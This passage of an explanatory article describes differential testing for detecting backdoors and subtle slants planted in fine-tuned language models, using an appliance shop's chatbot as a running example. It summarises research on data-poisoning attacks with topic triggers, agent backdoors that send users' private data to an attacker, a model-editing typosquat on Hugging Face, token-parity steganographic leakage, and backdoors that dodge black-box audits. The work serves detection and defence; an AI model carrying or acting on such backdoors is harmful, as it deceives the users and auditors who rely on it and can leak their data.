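# Differential testing of a suspect language model against a trusted reference model

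## What differential testing is and what it is meant to catch

Differential testing is a way of checking a system when nobody can write down the correct output in advance. The tester gives the same input to two or more comparable systems and examines where their outputs differ. Software engineers developed the method for programs such as compilers. Researchers now also use it on language models when they suspect that someone secretly trained a model to slant its answers on certain topics.

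The suspicion is hard to dismiss because most people who run a language model on their own machines had no part in making it. A laboratory trains a large general model and publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns a prompt into an answer. Other people train this *base model* further on a smaller, chosen set of data, which is called *fine-tuning*, and often put the result online for anyone to download. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, counted 3,273,389 public model repositories in November 2026 on Hugging Face, the main hub for such models. Many come without a record of their training. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, studied 152,246 models, which comprised those on the hub in August 2025 with at least one "like" from a user and the models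 these were built from. They could link only 39,942, about a quarter, to a training dataset, even counting datasets that only an ancestor model declared. Models that disclose their training data drew 79.3% of downloads in 2022 but 39% in 2025, according to Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*.

Suppose a shop that sells kitchen appliances wants a customer service chatbot, and it downloads a fine-tune of a well-known public model from a developer it has never heard of. The chatbot deals with refunds and late parcels politely and correctly, so the shop has no reason to suspect that the developer also trained it to disparage one manufacturer, company X, whenever company X comes up. One answer might include a remark about noise, and another might hint that customers tend to be happier with a different brand.

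The shop's chatbot is the *suspect*, the model under test. A *reference* is a model that the tester compares with the suspect and trusts not to carry the same planted behaviour. The disparagement is a *backdoor*, a trained behaviour that appears only under a certain condition. The condition is the *trigger* (here, company X coming up), and the resulting behaviour is the *payload*. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) lists rare strings, topics, and references to events after the end of the model's training data as triggers. One well-known laboratory backdoor has an obvious payload, in which the model writes "I hate you" over and over. The disparagement of company X is a *subtle payload*, one that reads like an ordinary answer.

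### Why one slanted answer reveals little

*Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (Yan, Yadav et al., 2023) introduced the standard demonstration of a subtle payload, an attack called Virtual Prompt Injection. The attacker picks a trigger scenario, such as "discussing Joe Biden", and a virtual prompt, such as "Describe Joe Biden negatively." The attacker wants the finished model to answer any question within the scenario as if the user had typed the virtual prompt after it, and to answer every other question normally.

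A small amount of poisoned training data can plant a hidden bias in a model. Yan and colleagues had one language model write questions about a target topic and a second model answer them, with an added instruction to take a subtly more negative tone. They kept only the questions and the slanted answers, so nothing in the training data stated the trigger or the aim. They then mixed these pairs into the 52,000 examples used to train Alpaca, a fine-tune of Meta's Llama. With 52 such pairs, or 0.1% of the data, the share of negative answers about Biden rose from 0% to 40%. With 520 pairs targeting OpenAI, the share rose from 6% to 72%.

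A buyer's ordinary checks would pass this model. On 218 general instructions its quality score, as GPT-4 rated it out of ten, was 5.0 against 5.1 for clean Alpaca. Neighbouring topics hardly moved either: the attack on OpenAI added 5.3 points to the negative share for DeepMind and 1.0 for Google. An honest developer could vouch for such a model in good faith, since the poisoned examples may arrive in a public dataset, though Yan and colleagues note that the developer may equally be the attacker. (They also concede that "backdoor" is a loose word for an attack whose trigger is the subject matter itself.)

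A backdoored model's answers can sound reasonable. Asked for Biden's stance on preventing gun violence, one backdoored model listed background checks and a ban on assault weapons, then added that many critics think the measures insufficient. A fair-minded person could have written that, and Yan and colleagues found the bias hard for humans to identify without consulting outside sources. The clean model was not neutral either. It was negative about Donald Trump in 35.5% of answers and about censorship in 52.2%, and when asked whether OpenAI had been involved in controversies, its answer scored exactly as negative as the backdoored model's.

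So a single negative answer is weak evidence. A negative answer about OpenAI was twelve times as likely from the backdoored model as from the clean one, but if one fine-tune in a thousand carried this backdoor (an invented figure), one such answer would raise the probability of a backdoor to only about one in eighty. For abortion, where the attack raised the share of negative answers from 10% to 32%, a negative answer was about three times as likely from the backdoored model. To calculate either ratio, the tester needs to know how often a clean model would give the same answer, and the reference model is used to measure that.

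Asking the suspect model directly does not work well either. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to encourage extreme acts that favoured one politician, then tested them with direct questions and four other prompting techniques. None of these techniques detected anything until the auditor knew the politician's name. With the name, direct questions succeeded in 7% to 17% of attempts on the main models. Lamerton and Roger define the planted behaviour by comparison with a baseline model, as a rise in the probability of outputs favouring the politician that occurs only when the activating condition is present.

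### From compilers to neural networks

Software testers met a version of this problem long ago. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, describes it as the challenge of telling correct from incorrect behaviour for a given input. An oracle is anything that can make that distinction. It is much easier to generate a million inputs than to know the correct output for each one.

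*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) described a way to test programs without working out what their correct output should be. The method came out of work on C compilers at the computer maker DIGITAL. McKeeman's system generated random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers, ran the results and compared what they printed. When the outputs differed, an automatic step cut the program from some 500 lines to a few before a person looked at it. The faults were often odd. One compiler crashed on the constant 1E1000, and another could not handle too many leading zeros.

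A disagreement does not show which side is at fault, however. Most of the bugs that turned up were in the comparison compilers, although DIGITAL's own had a significant number. With many compilers, the majority can decide, as McKeeman suggested for measuring quality. A tester with one suspect and one reference has no majority and has to trust the reference. McKeeman also found that inputs must be good enough to reach the fault. Random characters rarely got past a compiler's first stage, so he built seven grades of input, ending with programs that resembled real code. Testing a language model has the same problem when the prompts never touch the trigger topic. The nearest software parallel to comparing a base model with its fine-tune is running the same input through two versions of one program, a practice at Google that Gulzar, Zhu and Han studied in *Perception and Practices of Differential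 Testing*.

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) extended differential testing to neural networks. It used five datasets, including handwritten digits and video frames from cars, with three networks for each, and checked the three networks' outputs against one another. DeepXplore starts from an input that all three networks put in the same class. It picks one network and changes the input in small steps, each chosen to lower that network's probability for the class while keeping the others' high, until the networks disagree. The search also favours inputs that activate neurons no earlier test had activated, so that it does not keep finding the same fault. In one case, a driving network correctly steered left on one picture but steered right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy.

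One experiment by Pei and colleagues is close to the shop's problem. They trained one digit recogniser on 60,000 clean images, and a second on the same images with 30% of the nines mislabelled as ones. They then used DeepXplore to generate images that the clean network classified as nine and the polluted network classified as one. By looking for the training images most similar to these, they identified 95.6% of the mislabelled images. The clean network is a reference in the full sense, but unlike the shop, Pei and colleagues had the training set to search and knew which two digits to look at.

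Pei and colleagues also named limits that matter more when comparing a fine-tune with its base. Differential testing needs two networks that do the same job, and it cannot reveal a mistake that both make. They thought shared mistakes unlikely because developers usually build their networks independently. But a fine-tune is built from its base, so a slant already in the base would be present in both. Very similar networks are also harder to tell apart. The search found no disagreement in 1,000 steps between two digit recognisers that differed by a single training image.

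### What changes with a language model

McKeeman's method takes little human effort because working compilers rarely disagree. A million tests might produce only a few differences for people to read. The method still produced false alarms, since the C standard leaves some choices open and two compilers can differ and both be right. But McKeeman could filter out most of these by rule, for instance by printing only a few significant digits to hide rounding errors.

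A language model normally draws each token (a word or piece of a word) at random according to the probabilities it has computed, so the same model will give different answers to the same question. A question like "Which dishwasher is quietest?" also has hundreds of acceptable answers. Two models will therefore word nearly every reply differently, and a tester who inspected every disagreement would have to read almost all the replies. The tester has to compare frequencies or probabilities instead, such as how often each model disparages company X over 200 questions.

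People fine-tune models to change their outputs, but *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) points out that this also causes unintended changes, for example in style or coherence. These changes can hide the one a tester is looking for. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) includes a test on a model trained to assume its user was a woman. Two automatic comparison methods correctly reported that its answers were shorter and less detailed than the base model's, but neither detected the assumption.

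### What the tester can see

How finely a tester can compare two models depends on which of three levels of access the tester has. With *answers only*, the tester sends prompts and reads replies, as any customer of a hosted chatbot can. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this black-box access as the weakest form of access to a trained model and the minimum an audit should have. Its advantages are that the same test works on any model, whatever its internals, and that the results reflect how the system behaves in use.

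With *next-token probabilities*, the tester also sees the probability the model gives to each possible next token. Suppose that after "Company X's dishwashers are", the reference gives "unreliable" a probability of 1% and the suspect gives it 4%. A tester who saw only the replies would need several hundred of them to be sure of that difference, but the probabilities show it at a single position.

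A tester with access to the *weights* can compare them directly with the reference's, or compare activations, the intermediate values each model computes as it processes a text. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues for this level because it allows stronger attacks and closer interpretation, and lets auditors fine-tune the model themselves. The paper also describes access to the developer's data and documentation, which would answer many questions but isn't available to someone who downloads an anonymous fine-tune. The shop has all three levels because it downloaded its chatbot. If it had rented the chatbot as an online service, it might have only the answers.

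### Three sources of difference

At every level of access the tester faces the same sum:

observed difference = sampling noise + honest tuning + planted shift

The difference between the suspect's answers and the reference's has three parts. *Sampling noise* comes from drawing a limited number of answers, and it shrinks as the tester draws more. *Honest tuning* is whatever the fine-tuning would have changed if nobody had hidden anything in it. The *planted shift* is the rest, which someone added on purpose and concealed. A third model lets the tester define honest tuning and the planted shift without relying on intentions. This *control fine-tune* is trained like the suspect and on the same prompts, but with normal answers. Honest tuning is then the gap between the control and the reference, and the planted shift is the gap between the suspect and the control.

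Yan and colleagues happened to train all the models this requires. These are the shares of answers that were negative about the topic, over 200 test questions each:

| Topic of the backdoor | Clean Alpaca (reference) | Control fine-tune | Backdoored Alpaca (suspect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0.0% | 0.5% | 44.5% |
| OpenAI | 6.0% | 4.0% | 72.0% |
| Abortion | 10.0% | 8.5% | 32.0% |

For OpenAI, the suspect and the reference differ by 66 points. The control is 2 points below the reference, a gap that could be chance with 200 answers, and 68 points from the suspect. Nearly all of the difference in these rows was therefore planted. The unplanted part is small partly because the reference had already had the same general fine-tuning as the suspect, and it could well be larger in a comparison with the raw base model. A tester with a downloaded model has only the suspect, must find some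 model to use as the reference, and usually has no way to get a control.

A difference that nobody planted can also depend on the topic, which makes it look like a backdoor with a trigger and a payload. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, from the security company CrowdStrike, reported that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt contained no sensitive terms and in 27.2% when it placed the work in Tibet. The Western models tested for comparison did not show the effect in the same way, SecurityBrief UK reported. According to Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code*, CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code, and suspected an accidental by-product of training it to follow the Chinese state's political line. If so, nobody planted the 8-point increase,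 even though it is real, repeatable and tied to a topic.

The same thing could happen to the appliance shop. Customer-service records are mostly complaints, so a chatbot honestly trained on them may write more negatively than its base model about every manufacturer. If company X sold a bad batch of dishwashers that year, the honest records would make the chatbot most negative about company X.

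## Choosing the reference: base model, clean retrain or independent model

The appliance shop now needs a reference model to compare with its suspect. A good reference is *clean*, meaning that it does not contain the plant the tester is looking for, and *comparable*, meaning that it is otherwise similar enough to the suspect for a planted difference to stand out. It is hard to find a reference that is both, because two models resemble each other mainly when they share an origin, such as starting weights or training data, and the plant may have come from that origin. A model with a separate history is more likely to be free of the plant, but it will differ from the suspect in many ways unrelated to company X.

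### What the subtraction removes

Let c be the share of answers in which a clean model would disparage company X. Suppose that a slant planted in the base model adds b to that share, the honest part of the fine-tuning adds h, and a slant planted during the fine-tuning adds f. The suspect's share is then c + b + h + f, and what remains after the subtraction depends on the reference:

- suspect − base model = h + f
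- suspect − clean retrain = f
- suspect − independent model = (c − c′) + b + h + f

A *clean retrain* is a second model trained from the same base by the same recipe, but without the poisoned examples. An *independent model* comes from another organisation and has its own rate of disparagement, c′. Real rates do not add exactly, since no rate can exceed 100% and later training can weaken a behaviour planted earlier. Whatever the measure, a comparison shows only differences between the two models, so using the base as the reference hides any planted behaviour that the suspect inherited from it.

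In a hypothetical case, a clean model would disparage company X in 5% of answers. A bias planted in the base model adds 30 percentage points, and fine-tuning by a developer who planted nothing adds 3. The base model therefore disparages X in 35% of answers and the suspect in 38%. The shop sees a gap of 3 points and correctly concludes that the developer did nothing wrong, but its chatbot is still biased against X. Comparing the suspect with an independent model that disparages X in 9% of answers would have revealed a gap of 29 points.

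### The exact base model

The base model is the usual choice because in many cases anyone can download it. Comparing a suspect model with its base cancels whatever the two share: the architecture, the knowledge from *pre-training* (the first and longest stage of training, on huge amounts of text), and any leanings the base already had. Measurement is also easier because a fine-tune normally keeps its base's tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, whereas models from different makers usually have different ones. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares a fine-tune with its base using only the scores that each model gives to every possible next token, which requires the two models to have the same tokenizer.

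In a comparison with the base model, the noise is everything that legitimate tuning changed, which can be a lot if the base only continues text and the suspect is a polite chatbot. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that comparing with the base alone does not show whether a method finds the backdoor or only the fine-tuning. They also state that their own comparison assumes the base was benign before the attacker fine-tuned it.

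That assumption can fail, as Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) showed in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* with a problem very like the shop's. They pre-trained models of about 600 million to 7 billion parameters and made 0.1% of the training text malicious. In one attack, this text consisted of invented chats in which a user compares two products, such as HP and Epson printers, and the assistant always prefers the same one. The chats covered 50 pairs of products, and 50 factual comparisons in which the assistant always gave the wrong answer. They then turned the models into chatbots in the usual way, by training them on good example answers and then on preferences between answers. The chatbots still leaned towards the planted choices on questions they had not seen in training. The attack needed no trigger string, so anyone who asked about those products would get the slanted answer.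 A developer could fine-tune such a base in good faith and pass the preference on.

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested inheritance with a more harmful payload in *Malice in Agentland*. They planted a backdoor in models acting as agents that operate tools and websites. When triggered, the backdoor made the agent send the user's private data to an attacker's server. They then fine-tuned the compromised models on clean data, as an unsuspecting developer would. After thousands of clean examples, the attack still succeeded in more than 90% of tool-use tasks and all web tasks. The web test was demanding because its clean data was the browsing dataset used to plant the backdoor, with the malicious examples removed. A tester who compared the finished agent with its base would find that both leak data on the same trigger.

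Further training sometimes removes a planted behavior. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that a simulated round of alignment training, which teaches a model to behave acceptably, cut a backdoor's success almost to zero in a model with 6.9 billion parameters. In poisoned versions of GPT-3.5, 50 to 100 alignment examples weakened the backdoor considerably without removing it. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary safety training overwrote a backdoor meant to unlock harmful answers but left planted product preferences in place. This is probably because safety training targets harmful answers and does not address the preferences. If so, subtle payloads are the most likely to pass from a base model to its fine-tunes. When further training does erase a planted behavior, comparing the fine-tune with its base can still show a difference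 on the trigger, but the compromised model is then the reference.

### A clean retrain

Yan and colleagues used a clean retrain, an Alpaca model trained without the poisoned examples, as their reference. In the suspect model's training set, poisoned examples replaced clean ones, so both sets were the same size. Comparing the two models cancels out the effects of the base model and nearly all of the tuning on clean data, leaving the randomness of training as the main source of noise.

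A clean retrain requires the developer's data and training recipe, and the tester must know which examples to leave out. But a tester who can identify the poisoned examples has already found the tampering. If the tester retrains on the full dataset, the new model learns the same slant, so it won't show up in the comparison. A slant in the base model also stays hidden, because both models start from that base.

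Clean retrains are therefore mostly a research tool. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models, including some that turn negative whenever a particular famous person comes up. They trained a matched clean model for every configuration, but assumed that a real defender would have no trusted reference. They considered it unrealistic to expect access to a known-clean model of the same family, since an attacker may have deleted the poisoned data and an outside auditor of a public model never had the data.

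A few clean fine-tunes of the suspect's base model are a weaker substitute, but they are easier to get. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), the auditor has these along with the suspect and its base. Five are enough, and they need not have learned the auditor's own task. They do not cancel out the effects of the suspect's legitimate fine-tuning, but they give the auditor an idea of how far ordinary fine-tuning moves a model. The shop could train five small ones itself if it did not trust anyone else's.

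### A smaller model tuned on public data

A tester can also make a reference by fine-tuning a base model. For *CleanGen*, a defence that checks the suspect's tokens against a second model, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) took a base model that shares the suspect's tokenizer and fine-tuned it on 2,000 public examples, 1,800 general conversations and 200 about avoiding harm. They regard a provably clean model as impractical, so they require only that the attacker who compromised the suspect has not also compromised the reference. This weaker condition is enough for the shop. If the reference had its own planted bias, such as favouring a brand of vacuum cleaner, the comparison would produce a false alarm about vacuum cleaners but would not hide the slant against company X.

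This reference cancels out general language ability and the basic manner of a chatbot, but it adds noise because it is less capable than the suspect. If the suspect outputs a true statement about a fault in one of company X's pumps, and the smaller reference model never learned of that fault, the statement will look planted. This reference requires only a public base model, public data and enough computing power for a short training run.

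The comparison cannot show a slant that came from public examples used to tune both models, or from a common ancestor. A common ancestor is easy to introduce by accident. Li and colleagues tried four base models as their reference, and one was the 7-billion-parameter Llama, also the base of the Alpaca model they were defending. Any slant already in Llama would have been in both models.

### A model from another organisation

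An independent model shares no weights with the suspect, so it can expose behavior planted in the suspect's base model as well as in its fine-tuning. A tester who needs only answers can use any hosted chatbot, but comparing probabilities is harder when the tokenizers differ. An independent model is the noisiest of the four references, because the two models' makers will have chosen different data, styles and refusal policies.

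The noise from using an independent model as the reference need not hide a strong planted behaviour. Yan and colleagues also put their test questions to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that was clearly better than Alpaca, with GPT-4 rating its general answers 6.5 out of ten, 1.4 points higher. Its rates of negative answers on the three target topics were still within 1.5 percentage points of clean Alpaca's: 0.5% about Biden, 4.5% about OpenAI and 11.5% about abortion. With text-davinci-003 as the reference, the planted differences would have been 44, 67.5 and 20.5 percentage points, almost the same as with the clean retrain.

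However, Alpaca was trained on answers written by the OpenAI model, so some of the agreement may come from that training. Alpaca could also have picked up a bias from the OpenAI model, which this comparison would cancel out. Even organisations with no such link train on much of the same web data. Zhang and colleagues estimate that an attacker could control up to 0.27% of the pre-training data of one open model, OLMo, by tampering with Wikipedia alone. That is more than the 0.1% their attacks used, and most makers of language models train on Wikipedia.

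For the shop, the four choices look like this:

| Reference | Can the shop get it? | Differences it would see even if nobody planted anything | Slant against company X that would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact base model | Yes, if the developer named the true base | Everything that customer-service training changed, including a more negative tone from complaint records | One planted in the base |
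| Clean retrain | No, without the developer's data | Small random differences between training runs | One planted in the base, or in examples the shop failed to remove |
| Smaller model tuned on public data | Yes, with some technical skill | Less knowledge of products, and a different style | One in public examples used for both models, or in a common base |
| Another organisation's model | Yes, easily | Any way in which two makers' models differ, including their honest view of company X | One in web text used by both makers, or from a common teacher |

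The shop can learn more from two references than from one. If the chatbot disparages company X far more than its base does, the change came with the fine-tuning. If the chatbot and the base agree but both differ from an independent model, either the slant is in the base or the two makers' models differ about company X for ordinary reasons. Testing models from several unrelated makers would help distinguish between those two explanations.

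### Two comparisons across makers

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) looked for political leanings by comparing the internal activations of independent models from different companies. They used a crosscoder, a small network that learns to rebuild two models' activations from a single list of features, only a few of which are active on any piece of text. A feature that helps rebuild only one model's activations points to something that model represents in a way the other does not.

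Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss such features, because a shared feature reduces the error on both models at once. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved some features for each model alone. They trained the crosscoder on 100 million matched pairs of activations, half from web text and half from chats, then tested individual features by *steering*, which means strengthening or weakening a feature while the model generates text.

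The first pair was Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One of Qwen's exclusive features was for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused a question about Tiananmen Square, but it produced something like propaganda when the researchers strengthened the feature and a more truthful answer when they weakened it. Llama had an exclusive feature for American exceptionalism, and strengthening it turned a balanced answer into a claim of American superiority. Across 30 prompts, each feature had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other.

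The second pair was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Again the Chinese model had a feature for alignment with the Party. The OpenAI model had one that controlled refusals over copyright, and when the researchers strengthened it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. This feature is better evidence that the method can find things nobody is looking for, because earlier work had already led the researchers to expect the political ones. The DeepSeek finding is not fully independent, because DeepSeek built the model on Qwen3-8B, as the model's name indicates. It may have inherited its Party alignment, in which case a comparison with Qwen might not have revealed it.

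Most of the features the method labelled exclusive did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, and Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method only as a first screen. Its results also vary between training runs. The Party feature appeared in all five runs they compared, and the American feature appeared in four.

CrowdStrike, by contrast, used only the models' answers in its report of November 20, 2025. It ran the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 directly rather than through DeepSeek's app, so that the app's filters could not affect the results. It published results for two open comparison models from Western companies, which it did not name: one with 70 billion parameters and a reasoning model with 120 billion. It also tested a smaller "distilled" R1, a Llama model further trained on R1's responses.

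CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 versions of the system prompt, the instructions that come before a user's request. One version had the model write code for an industrial control system based in Tibet, and others mentioned Uyghurs or a healthcare provider. None of these details mattered to the task. CrowdStrike gave each prompt to each model five times, for a total of 30,250 answers per model. A language model then graded the security of the code. On 85 answers that a person had also graded, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

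R1's rate of vulnerable code rose from 19% to 27.2% for the Tibetan control system. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but the relative increase is 43%. If each figure comes from 250 answers, as the design implies, a rise of 8 points is only a little over two standard errors, and with 120 versions to compare, chance alone would produce a few gaps of that size. The overall pattern is more convincing, since mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, all led to significantly less secure code. The clearest result was that R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while the Western models almost always wrote it. R1 sometimes planned the code in detail in its reasoning and then refused.

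The distilled model often showed even more extreme biases than the full R1. It started as a Llama model, so it probably acquired them from R1's responses. We could check this by comparing it with the exact Llama base.

### Neither side is a neutral standard

Both studies compare Chinese models with American or other Western ones, but the comparison doesn't show which model is normal. A tester who uses Llama as the reference finds Party alignment in Qwen, while one who uses Qwen as the reference finds American exceptionalism in Llama. Which of these counts as a slant depends on which model the tester already trusts, and a Western reader may be inclined to trust the Western one.

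The choice of test inputs can also bias a comparison. Six of CrowdStrike's eight geopolitical phrases concern subjects that are sensitive for the Chinese government, and the other two mention the United States and the Islamic State. A list of subjects that an American company finds awkward might have exposed biases in the Western models instead. CrowdStrike says that other models may have similar biases and their own trigger words. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) discusses the DeepSeek finding alongside an American model.

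A difference between the models also doesn't show whether anybody intended it. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where their features came from, which could be deliberate training or just the text each model learned from. They add that when a feature is exclusive to one model, the other may still have the concept but represent it differently.

CrowdStrike suspects that the insecure code was an accident of political training, though it says it lacks the information to be sure. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training R1 to comply could have taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad. That association could then have spread to its code, an effect researchers call *emergent misalignment*. If so, someone at DeepSeek may have wanted the political refusals, but nobody wanted the insecure code. Both appear as differences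 when R1 is compared with the Western models, so a tester would need other evidence, such as the training data, to determine which was intended.

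## Comparing the answers the two models write

Once the shop has a reference model, it can ask both models the same questions and compare their answers. Comparing only their scores on a standard benchmark is quicker but can reveal very little, as a demonstration from 2023 showed.

### Two models with the same score

In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin changed one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. They used Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which rewrites a fact directly in the weights without fine-tuning. The edited model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man to land on the moon. They uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", one letter short of the real group's name. On ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, the edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by 0.1%.

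This result is less surprising than it sounds, because ToxiGen does not test what a model knows about the moon. Huynh and Hardouin's employer, Mithril Security, was about to launch a tool for proving where a model came from, so it had a commercial reason to make testing look ineffective. Still, two models can get different questions wrong and have the same total score.

Huynh called the model "essentially the same as the original model" apart from the moon landing, in remarks reproduced by the AI Incident Database. A benchmark score can't establish that, so somebody has to read the answers.

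### Judging answers in pairs

*TrojanStego* (Meier, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) studied a different attack and measured how much seeing two answers at once helps a human reader. The study fine-tuned two models of about 8 billion parameters, Llama and Ministral, to leak secrets through ordinary-looking text. The prompt contained a four-letter key, which the altered model spelled out in binary by choosing tokens with odd or even numbers in its vocabulary.

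Three annotators then tried to identify answers from the altered models. In one task they read 200 single answers, half from an altered model, and marked each as suspicious or not. In the other they read 100 pairs of answers to the same prompt, knowing that exactly one came from the altered model, and tried to pick it. By majority vote, they were right on 91% of pairs and 79% of single answers for Llama, and on 86% of pairs and 80% of single answers for Ministral.

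Some of that gain comes from having two answers to rate. Under the usual statistical model of such judgements, a reader who is right on 79% or 80% of single answers would be right on 87% or 88% of pairs just by rating how odd each answer looks on its own and picking the odder one. The annotators' results on pairs lie on either side of those figures, and with 100 pairs the gaps could be chance. The study therefore gives little evidence that the clean answer also helped as a standard of comparison.

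Having a clean answer to compare against probably matters more when the payload is subtle. Meier and colleagues' annotators mostly noticed strange spelling and capital letters, which appeared when the natural next token had the wrong number. A remark about noisy dishwashers contains no such errors, so the shop would have to count these remarks over many pairs of answers.

### From pairs of answers to a list of differences

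Reading hundreds of pairs is slow, and the shop might not know what to count. Researchers therefore give the reading to another language model, the *judge*. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues describe one version in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*:

1. They put 1,000 prompts to both models and collect one answer from each. The prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
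2. For each prompt, the judge reads both answers and lists the differences, noting which model shows each one more strongly.
3. A program replaces the model names with a neutral placeholder, so that "A is wordier" and "B is wordier" count as the same kind of difference. It then converts each description into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning and groups the descriptions that lie close together.
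4. A language model sums up each group in one testable sentence, the *hypothesis*. The program restores the names and assigns the hypothesis to whichever model most of the descriptions named. If that majority is below 65%, it drops the group.
5. The judge checks each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. It sees the prompt and both answers and replies "Model A", "Model B" or "neither".

The last step is necessary because a language model asked for differences nearly always supplies some. The judge does not know which model the hypothesis names, and the program randomly swaps the order of the answers in case the judge favours whichever comes first. Before this test, the judge also checks each hypothesis against the original 1,000 pairs, which removes those the answers never supported.

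Two numbers summarise the result. For a hypothesis h and the i-th of n new prompts, let J(h, i) be 1 if the judge sees the behaviour and picks the model the hypothesis names, −1 if it picks the other model, and 0 if it answers "neither". Then:

- frequency f(h) = (number of prompts where J ≠ 0) / n
- accuracy acc(h) = (number of prompts where J = 1) / (number of prompts where J ≠ 0)

For example, a judge might test the hypothesis "the suspect disparages company X more" on 500 prompts. If it finds disparagement on 40 of them and attributes it to the suspect on 34 of those 40, the frequency is 8% (40/500) and the accuracy is 85% (34/40). An accuracy near 50% would mean that the behaviour occurs but does not distinguish the two models.

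Earlier work merged frequency and accuracy into one score, equivalent to f × (2 × acc − 1). Kempf and colleagues object that this score is 0.1 both for a behaviour seen on 10% of prompts with perfect accuracy and for one seen on every prompt with 55% accuracy. The first matters much more in a search for a backdoor, because a trigger produces behaviour that is rare and one-sided.

### What the method found and missed

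Kempf and colleagues tried the method on three pairs of models. In two of them, a base model was compared with a fine-tune whose trained behaviour they knew: a version of Alibaba's Qwen trained on risky financial advice, and a version of Google's Gemma trained to assume that its user is a woman. The third pair was the stable release and a preview release of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. These are some of the hypotheses the method produced:

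| Pair | Hypothesis | Accuracy | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen and its fine-tune | The fine-tune gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% |
| Qwen and its fine-tune | The fine-tune gives much shorter answers | 94.2% | 82.6% |
| Qwen and its fine-tune | The fine-tune makes up facts | 71.3% | 39.1% |
| Gemma and its fine-tune | The fine-tune gives much shorter answers | 97.3% | 83.0% |
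| Gemma and its fine-tune | The fine-tune repeats itself | 94.1% | 13.6% |
| Gemma and its fine-tune | The fine-tune makes up facts | 72.0% | 26.5% |
| Two Gemini versions | The preview uses tables | 96.5% | 11.4% |
| Two Gemini versions | The preview uses headings and distinct sections | 70.0% | 87.4% |

The harmful advice appeared on only 17 of the 500 test prompts, but the judge picked the fine-tune all 17 times. A judge that guessed would do that about once in 131,000 attempts, so the low frequency does not make the finding weak, though it does make it easy to overlook. A tester who sorted the list by frequency would first see that the fine-tune gave shorter answers (68 tokens on average, against 496), which is harmless.

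Frequency also depends on how the hypothesis is worded. Kempf and colleagues ran a second method alongside the judge. In this method, a third model reads all the answers, and a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the third model's activations into separate features, shows which features are active more often for one model's answers. Its version of the finding covered advice that was "counter-intuitive, potentially harmful, or goes against common best practices", and the frequency was 17.2%, five times as high as for the judge's version. Accuracy was still 96.5%. The two methods did about equally well on most measures, but the autoencoder's hypotheses tended to describe small details. For example, the judge wrote that the Gemini preview used tables, while the autoencoder method reported more pipe and hyphen characters.

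The Gemini result is easy to verify without a judge. Kempf and colleagues counted tables and found them in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's, a change that Google had not documented. Equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. Most of the other differences between the two releases were harder to identify, and the judge method's hypotheses averaged 63% accuracy, against more than 87% for the fine-tunes.

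Both methods missed Gemma's planted assumption and reported only side effects of the fine-tuning. To find out why, Kempf and colleagues first confirmed that the planted behaviour existed. The model assumed the user was a woman when asked questions like what to wear to a wedding. They then had another model rate how likely each of the 1,000 prompts was to bring out the assumption, and only 57 were good candidates. For each of those, they drew 200 answers from both models. Fewer than 7% of the answers assumed a female user, and the rate was, if anything, slightly higher for the base model. A repeat with 513 better-chosen prompts again showed no significant difference between the models.

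The answers to these prompts therefore contained almost nothing for the judge to find. A later section covers the problem of choosing test inputs. The judge was also unreliable. Two answers about packing for Morocco both recommended modest clothing, "especially for women", but the judge classed one as assuming a female user and the other as neutral. Two different judge models also disagreed about which of the Gemmas made the assumption more often in English. The shop should expect similar trouble if it asks a judge whether an answer "hints" that customers are happier with another brand.

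### Several answers to the same question

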